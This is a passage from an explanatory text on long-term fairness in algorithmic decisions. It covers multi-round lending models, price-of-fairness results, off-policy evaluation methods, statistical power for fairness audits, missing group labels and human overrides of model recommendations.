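Liu and colleagues studied a single round of lending. *Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) extended their model to 100 steps in simulations described in *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020). Applicants could return for more loans with their new scores, and the bank set its cut-offs using the results of its earlier loans.

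In these simulations, equal opportunity widened the gap in credit scores compared with maximising profit, because the bank sometimes used a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group and lent it too much. In the one-round test on real scores, by contrast, equal opportunity looked harmless. The disadvantaged group also received many more loans in the simulations, so whether the constraint helped it depends on whether welfare means credit scores or access to credit.

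The simulations also showed that a policy can meet equal opportunity at every step but not overall. Suppose that in year 1 the bank lends to 50% of the people in each group who would repay, and in year 2 to 90%. Group A has 100 such people in year 1 and 300 in year 2, while group B has 300 and then 100. Over the two years, the bank lends to 320 of A's 400 good borrowers (80%) but only 240 of B's 400 (60%).

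Later simulations showed other problems that cannot be seen from selection rates alone. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), a fairness constraint narrowed the gap in approvals over several lending cycles, but the disadvantaged group's credit scores barely improved with or without it. All of these models are simplified. VentureBeat's *Google's ML-fairness-gym lets researchers study the long-term effects of AI's decisions* reports that the developers of ML-fairness-gym cautioned that its best policies would not necessarily work in the real world.

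### Limiting the gap in scores

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, put the constraint on the scores themselves. A policy is fair if, after the bank has made its loans and the scores have changed,

|average score of A − average score of B| ≤ α

They sort applicants into four categories by the expected effect of a loan. The last column uses the break-even points from the example above.

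| Category | Bank's expected result | Borrower's expected score | Repayment chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable and improving | profit | rises | 0.8 or more |
| Investment candidates | loss | rises | two thirds to 0.8 |
| Unprofitable and degrading | loss | falls | below two thirds |
| Extractive candidates | profit | falls | nobody |

Jabbari and Wang assume that the extractive category is empty, as it is here. If the bank lost only as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, it would break even on applicants with a 0.5 chance of repaying. Applicants whose chance is between 0.5 and two thirds would then be extractive, and the bank could profit for years from loans that lower their scores.

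In a single round, the price of fairness can approach 100% even when the groups are almost identical. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members, and the bank refuses 990 in each group because they have almost no chance of repaying. The other ten in A are certain to repay. The other ten in B have slightly lower scores and a two-thirds chance of repaying. If a default costs the bank twice what a repaid loan earns, lending to B's ten produces, on average, no profit and no change in scores.

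Lending to all ten good borrowers in A raises A's average score by 10 × 75 / 1,000 = 0.75 points. If the groups start with almost the same average and α is 0.075, the bank can lend to only one of the ten and loses 90% of its profit. Refusing the other nine is levelling down, because it does not help B.

However, the result depends on a very strict limit. Credit scores in the American data run from 300 to 850, and in this example even a one-point limit would cost the bank nothing. The proof shows that similar groups do not guarantee a low cost, but a regulator is unlikely to set a limit this strict.

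### Why investment can pay over many rounds

Over many rounds, the bank can narrow the gap by raising B's scores instead of holding A's down. Jabbari and Wang's investment policy lends to everyone whose expected score would rise, including people the bank at first expects to lose money on. As these people repay, their scores rise and they become profitable. Eventually nearly all of them reach the maximum score in both groups, and the remaining gap comes mainly from people who never got loans. The bank's early losses are limited while its later profits continue, so the share of profit it loses shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

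The proofs of this need strong assumptions, because a run of bad luck could push many borrowers into the degrading category before their scores have risen. In one version, the bank stops lending to anyone who defaults once, and every eligible borrower must have a very low chance of default. If scores run from 0 to 100, group A leads by 20 points among eligible borrowers, and we set the proof's unspecified constant at 10 or more, the limit on that chance would be 2% or less. The investment candidates in the table have a 20% to 33% chance of default, so this version excludes them.

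The other version allows more defaults but gives each person many loans before updating their score, so that luck averages out. If a repayment adds 2 points and a default subtracts 10, a horizon of 100 rounds requires about 276 loans per person per round.

The one-round and many-round results also concern different values of the fairness limit α. In one round, the price of fairness approaches 100% as α approaches zero. The first many-round proof guarantees a low price of fairness only if α exceeds the amount that people in the degrading category contribute to either group's average score. If they make up 30% of a group and have an average score of 40, that amount is 12 points on a 100-point scale. The proofs therefore do not show that patience keeps the price of fairness low when the limit is strict.

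### The experiments

Jabbari and Wang used the FICO credit data only to test a single round, with White people as 70% of the population and Black people as 30%. The price of fairness fell as they loosened the limit, and it reached zero at a tighter limit in synthetic data than in the FICO data. They did not test the investment policy on real scores.

The multi-round test simulated a million people over 100 rounds. Average scores started at 90 in group A and 70 in group B, and a person's repayment chance equalled their score divided by 100. The investment policy reduced the gap and earned more in total than the other three policies: maximising immediate profit, limiting the gap to a small amount, and forcing the expected gap to zero in every round.

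The settings printed in the paper do not fit this result. In them, the bank gains 2 from a repayment and loses 2 from a default, while the borrower's score rises by 2 after a repayment and falls by 14 after a default. A loan would then lower the expected score of anyone below 87.5, including almost all of group B, so investment could not have closed the gap. The two penalties were probably swapped in print. With −14 for the bank and −2 for the borrower, the settings fit both the result and the paper's assumptions.

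With these corrected settings, the bank also has to be patient. On average, the first loan to someone in group B with a score of 70 raises their score by 0.8 points and loses the bank 2.8. On the average path, the borrower becomes profitable after about 16 loans, when the bank has lost about 26 in total. Since the bank earns at most 2 per loan, it takes about 34 loans to recover its losses. A bank that discounts future profits by 5% per round would never recover them.

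### Where the argument could fail

Few lenders plan 34 loans ahead for one customer. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) describes a similar result for opportunities such as college places, where a planner who counts only the current generation does best by taking no positive action. A public agency or a subsidised lender is more likely to plan far enough ahead.

Competition makes the problem worse. In the example, a rival bank could wait until the borrower's score reached 87.5 and then offer a cheaper loan. The first bank would bear the whole loss of 26 and the rival would get the profit. Investment is therefore more plausible where the organisation keeps the benefit, for example when the health system that pays for preventive care also pays for later hospital stays.

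A group's average score can also hide large differences between its members. In one set of lending simulations in *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), which used forms of equal opportunity as the constraint, about a quarter of one group and a fifth of the other never received a loan. The constraint changed how many loans each group received but not how unevenly they were spread among its members. Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that their own measure does not ensure fairness between individuals.

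The model also assumes that the same people keep applying. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate applicants who may leave after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers. If rejected people stop applying, the average score of the remaining applicants may rise even though nobody's situation has improved. A modeller should therefore still count the people who have left when calculating the group's average.

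Jabbari and Wang's bank can make any number of loans. In a programme with a fixed number of places, investing in one person means refusing another who might benefit immediately, so the price of fairness may fall more slowly or not at all.

### Constraining the condition

To use this approach, a modeller adds the condition that matters, such as a credit score or a measure of health, to the state of the decision model. Let n(g, t, s) be the share of group g with score s in period t, and let x(g, t, s, a) be the share who have that score and for whom the bank takes action a. The constraints are

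sum over a of x(g, t, s, a) = n(g, t, s)

n(g, t+1, s′) = sum over s and a of x(g, t, s, a) × P(s′ | s, a)

(average score of A in period T) − (average score of B in period T) ≤ α

This is the occupancy program with separate variables for each period. Each average is the sum of s × n(g, T, s), so the constraint is linear. The optimiser can lend to the groups at any rates that bring their average scores close enough by period T.

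If the model limits only the gap, the bank can still meet that limit by levelling down. A floor on B's average score avoids this. The modeller can also set floors for earlier periods so that the bank does not postpone all the improvement until the end.

Liu and colleagues suggest a simpler version for a single round, which maximises the disadvantaged group's average improvement subject to a limit on lost profit. In the first example, 20% of group B had a repayment chance of 0.9 and the rest had a chance of 0.5, so this rule would lend only to the 20%. If the rest had a chance of 0.7 and the limit on lost profit allowed it, the bank would lend to everyone in B. That would raise the group's average score by 16.5 points and cost the bank 31% of its profit. Under demographic parity, the bank lent to 60% of B in both cases.

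The program becomes large when there are many possible scores and periods. Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, represent the state of the population with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, design policies around the system's long-run equilibrium, so they don't have to choose a final period.

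### What the modeller must know about the dynamics

The program needs P(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving from each score to every other, both for people who get a loan and for those who do not. Small errors in these chances matter most for investment candidates, who are close to the break-even point. If the bank estimates a group's repayment chance at 0.7 and the true figure is 0.65, a loan changes their expected score by −3.75 points instead of +7.5. If the chance is 0.7 but a default lowers the score by 300 points instead of 150, the expected change is −37.5. In either case, the optimiser's output would show the gap closing while the loans were widening it.

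The modeller also has to know whether a higher score makes a person more likely to repay. Jabbari and Wang assume that it does, and the investment policy depends on this assumption. But a score may only record how reliable someone already was. Repaying a loan would then raise the score without changing the person's chance of repaying the next one, so an unprofitable borrower would stay unprofitable. The groups' average scores could therefore converge without any change in their circumstances.

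A bank sees repayments only from people it has lent to. A profit-maximising bank has not lent to investment candidates, so it has no repayment data on the group for which the data matter most. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that estimate a different policy's delayed impact by reweighting later outcomes. Reweighting cannot supply outcomes that were never observed, so the bank would first have to make a limited number of trial loans below its usual cut-off.

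*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) offers some protection against estimation errors. Its algorithm keeps the probability of returning a model with an unfair delayed impact below a level the user chooses, and it finds a fair model if one exists and there are enough data. The guarantee concerns the delayed impact measured in the data, so it would not protect a bank whose customers later faced a recession. Liu and colleagues think that over longer periods such economic changes may matter more than the lending policy, so a bank should update its estimates and solve the program again as new outcomes arrive.

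## Testing whether the decisions are fair

An analyst can run the first tests of a fair decision model before anyone uses it by solving it several times and comparing the solutions. Later tests need records of past decisions, and the last ones need real outcomes.

### Checks before use

The analyst first solves the model with and without the constraint and lists everyone whose decision changes. In this version of the care programme, each group has 100 patients, but there are 60 places. The highest score is 0.8, which 50 patients in group a and 20 in group b have. The analyst then gradually tightens the limit on the gap in places between the groups.

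| Limit on the gap | Places, a and b | Expected beneficiaries, a and b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one possible solution) | 50 and 10 | 40 and 8 | 48 |
| 20 points | 40 and 20 | 32 and 16 | 48 |
| 10 points | 35 and 25 | 28 and 18.5 | 46.5 |
| 0 points | 30 and 30 | 24 and 21 | 45 |

The first two rows have the same total, so half of the original gap depended only on which of the tied solutions the solver happened to return. Santa González, Piansky and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Fairness*, advise examining the alternatives. The analyst can find the fairest one by fixing the total at 48 and solving again to minimise the gap.

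The shadow price of the limit is zero above 20 points and 0.15 patients per point below 20. A shadow price of zero can mean that the limit does not reduce the total, or that an error in the constraint makes it permit everything, as with the mistaken formula for the 80 percent rule. If places must be whole numbers, the solver may not report a usable shadow price, but the analyst can solve again with a slightly different limit and compare the totals.

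A plot of total benefit against the gap is flat as the gap narrows from 40 points to 20, and then slopes down. A limit looser than 20 points would leave a gap that could be narrowed to 20 without losing any benefit. A sudden drop in such a plot would show a limit that reduces total benefit much more than the slightly looser one before it.

The analyst also compares each group's benefit across the rows. Moving from a 20-point limit to equal places leaves group a with eight fewer beneficiaries and group b with five more. The constraint would be levelling down if group a lost beneficiaries and group b gained none, or if places stayed empty.

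### Estimating outcomes for decisions nobody took

All of these checks rely on the model's own predictions. Past records offer an independent test, but they show only what happened under the decisions staff actually took.

Suppose a group has 50 strong cases and 50 weak ones. An office serves each strong case with probability 0.8 and each weak one with probability 0.2, and the service succeeds for 90% of strong cases and 30% of weak ones. On average, the office serves 40 strong cases and 10 weak ones and has 36 + 3 = 39 successes. The raw success rate is 39/50, or 78%. If the office served the whole group, the rate would be 60%.

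Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each outcome by the probability of the decision that led to it. Each strong case served then counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people, and each weak one as 1/0.2 = 5:

(36 × 1.25 + 3 × 5) / 100 = 60%

The correction matters when comparing groups. Suppose a second group has the same mix of cases, but the office served everyone in it with probability 0.5. Its raw success rate is 60%, so the two groups' raw rates differ by 18 points even though the service works equally well for both.

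The same method can evaluate any new policy. The analyst keeps only the people whose past decision matches what the new policy would have chosen, and weights their outcomes:

estimate = (1/n) × sum of (outcome / probability of the past decision)

Doubly robust estimation adds a predictive model. It starts with the predicted outcome for everyone under the new policy. For each person whose past decision matches, it then adds

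(actual outcome − predicted outcome) / probability of the past decision

Suppose the model correctly predicts a 90% success rate for strong cases but wrongly predicts 50% for weak ones, for an average of 70%. The office served ten weak cases, and three succeeded instead of the predicted five. Each of these cases counts five times, so the correction is −2 × 5 = −10 successes per 100 people, which brings the estimate back to 60%.

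| What is wrong | Predictions alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Predictions (50% for weak cases) | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Probabilities (0.5 for everyone) | 60% | 78% | 60% |
| Both | 70% | 78% | 66% |

The method gives the right answer if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. Applying it to each group separately gives an estimate of the gap between groups. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) does this while training a policy and raises a penalty whenever the estimated gap exceeds the limit.

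### When these estimates break down

If the office had never served a weak case, there would be no weak-case outcomes to weight. Dividing by the 100 people in the group would give 45%, and dividing by the sum of the weights would give 90%. For weak cases, doubly robust estimation would rely entirely on the model's predictions. The weights should add up to roughly the size of the group, so a sum of only 50 would be a warning sign.

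Unrecorded reasons for past decisions are harder to notice. Suppose half of the weak cases are motivated and succeed 50% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. If staff could see who was motivated and served only those weak cases, five of the ten they served would succeed. The weighted estimate would be 70% instead of 60%, and the weights would still add up to 100. An analyst can discover this problem only by asking staff how they decided, or avoid it by making some decisions at random.

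Both methods also assume that the decision made about one person does not affect another person's outcome. This assumption could fail if a policy sent many refugees to the same city, where they competed for the same jobs.

Small probabilities make the estimates imprecise, because a person with a 0.5% chance of getting their past decision counts as 200 people. Many researchers therefore use predictions alone. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found that 53 of 55 papers in *Management Science* had done this. But an optimiser tends to choose decisions whose benefits the model overstates. In a simulation of refugee matching where no policy could do better than random assignment, predictions alone showed gains of about 60%. Training separate models to choose the policy and to evaluate it does not reliably solve the problem.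 If the model overstates benefits more for one group, the estimated gap between groups will also be wrong.

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) rechecked their earlier American results after this criticism in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They used the original data to compare estimates of the increase in the employment rate, which they had previously estimated at 33.7%.

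| Method | Estimated gain (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 13.2 | none |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Doubly robust, small locations combined | 14.6 | 1.4 to 27.7 |

The estimates are similar in size, which is some evidence against a large bias. But two of the three intervals include zero, and an estimate for a single group of refugees would be even less precise. Combining locations that received under 1% of people avoids the largest weights, but the policy must then assign people at random among those locations.

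### Measuring the true gap

Once outcomes arrive, the analyst can calculate the true gap, which may be large even when the enforced gap is zero, as in Osei's census experiment. For two groups with success rates p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap is

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Suppose 55% of the 2,000 people in a large group have a good outcome, compared with 50% of the 100 people in a small group. The gap is five points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −5 to 15, so the small group could be well behind or slightly ahead.

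The usual 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap that is about 2.8 times its standard error, the square root in the formula. If the other group is much larger and both rates are near 50%, the standard error is about 0.5/√n, where n is the size of the small group. The smallest detectable gap is then about 1.4/√n, so detecting a gap of 0.05 requires n = (1.4/0.05)² = 784.

| People in the small group | Smallest detectable gap | Chance of detecting a five-point gap |
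|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points | 17% |
| 400 | 7 points | 52% |
| 784 | 5 points | 80% |
| 3,136 | 2.5 points | over 99% |

If both groups are small, each needs about 1,570 people. Equal opportunity needs more data because it compares only people who truly need the resource. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that the sample size that matters for this comparison is the number of such people in the smaller group. If one person in ten needs the resource, that group must have about 7,840 people to include 784 who need it. The office also has to find out which of the people it turned away needed it.

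Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If the office rejects half of all applicants, it would reject all four members of a group by chance 6% of the time, so even that result would not be significant at the 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the combinations of group size and rejection rate for which no result can be conclusive.

A test may therefore find no gap only because the group was small. In simulations in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), the same 15-point gap was statistically significant in about 9% of runs with five people in the group and 95% with 120. The paper recommends reporting the raw gap, its interval, the number of people and the smallest detectable gap, and treating the result for a small group as unresolved instead of fair. The organisation can then collect more data, combine similar groups or examine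 the decision process, including which features the model uses.

Frequent testing creates the opposite problem. With 15 independent comparisons and no real gaps, there is a 54% chance that at least one appears significant at the 5% level, so the analyst needs to correct for multiple tests. Roy and colleagues simulated automatic monitoring with an alarm that adds up deviations in the gap over time. Its errors depended much more on which patients were simulated than on the disease, so a threshold that worked for one set of patients could fail for the next.

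### Missing group labels

Organisations often do not know which group each person belongs to. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a child protection agency in Colorado that had no record of ethnicity for 34% of the children in their sample.

Even then, an auditor can calculate the largest and smallest gaps that fit the records. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants. The office selected 300 of the 500 people it knows are in group A, 80 of the 160 it knows are in group B, and 190 of the 340 whose group it does not know. At one extreme, the 190 people selected from those 340 are all in group A and the 150 rejected are all in group B. At the other extreme, the 190 are all in group B and the 150 are all in group A.

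| What the auditor knows or assumes | Selection rate of A minus selection rate of B |
|---|---|
| People without labels resemble the rest of their group | 10 points |
| Nothing about the people without labels | −31 to 45 points |
| 20% of the people without labels are in group B | −10 to 28 points |

Knowing only group B's overall share of the missing labels halves the range. An auditor who knew the share in each neighbourhood could repeat the calculation for each one and combine the results. This would narrow the range further where one group made up nearly the whole neighbourhood.

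*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) develops this idea for separate datasets that share some variables. For example, a lender's records may contain decisions and postcodes, while a census contains postcodes and ethnicity. In the paper's tests, the range always contained the true value, and the average of the possible values was close to it. The tests used few variables and one type of fairness measure, so the method may be less precise elsewhere.

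If the range of possible gaps includes both zero and a serious gap, the auditor cannot conclude that the decisions are fair. Asking a random sample of the unlabeled people which group they belong to would help more than another calculation.

### When staff override the model

In many organisations, the model only recommends a decision, and staff can override it. Suppose it recommends 30 places for each of two groups of 100 people. If staff move three of group B's places to group A, they change only 5% of the places, but the gap between the groups' rates rises from zero to six percentage points. An auditor should therefore record each recommendation, the final decision and the reason for any change, and calculate the gap before and after overrides.

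Human overrides of an algorithm can narrow or widen racial gaps. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose judgement reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. It also describes a study in which judges' discretion widened racial gaps in pretrial detention. According to *Man and machine* (2026), earlier research on sentencing found that a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment all predicted when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice.

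Grimon and Mills report a randomized trial with teams that decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for a random half of families and were free to ignore it. Among the 4,681 children in the trial, an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower when the score was available. Differences in this index by race, ethnicity, sex and income were 50% to 80% smaller, but none of these reductions was statistically significant.

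The sample included only about 170 Black children. With half in each arm, the smallest detectable change in their investigation rate would be about 20 percentage points, and the estimated change was a fall of 13. The clearest difference was among children with below-median risk scores. Without the score, teams investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children, and with it the rates were similar. Some of these comparisons involve only a few dozen children.

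The teams investigated no more high-scoring children than before, so they did not simply follow the score. They could also consider the current allegation, which the algorithm did not use. Grimon and Mills estimate that staff with the score probably achieved better outcomes for children, and more equity, than the algorithm alone would have. This comparison is less certain than the trial's results because the agency could not legally test decisions made without staff.

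In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) tested recommendations for placing refugees in Swiss cantons. Officers followed about 97% of recommendations, whether these came from the algorithm or from a process that imitated existing practice. When they overrode one, they often cited family ties or medical needs. Over three years, the algorithm's recommendations raised the share of months refugees spent in work by 2.2 percentage points, from 22.3%. This estimate includes the effect of overrides because the researchers compared refugees by which process produced their recommendation, whether or not officers followed it.

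The same design could measure the effect on a fairness gap, but it would need many people. With 2,000 cases, the interval for the overall effect was 0.05 to 4.33 points. For a group with a tenth of the cases, the interval would extend about seven points on either side of the estimate. One test is also not enough, because the effect can change over time. It was close to zero for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic had changed the job market, and 3.9 points for those placed later.

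A modeller can plan for overrides. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a method by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet that chooses recommendations assuming staff will sometimes return to their usual practice. Suppose staff follow 80% of recommendations in both groups, and their usual practice favours group A by 20 points. Recommendations with no gap would then lead to a final gap of 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. Removing it would require recommendations that favour group B by five points, since 0.8 × (−5) + 4 = 0. If staff noticed this and overrode more of the recommendations for group B, the gap would return, so the auditor would have to measure it again after changing the recommendations.
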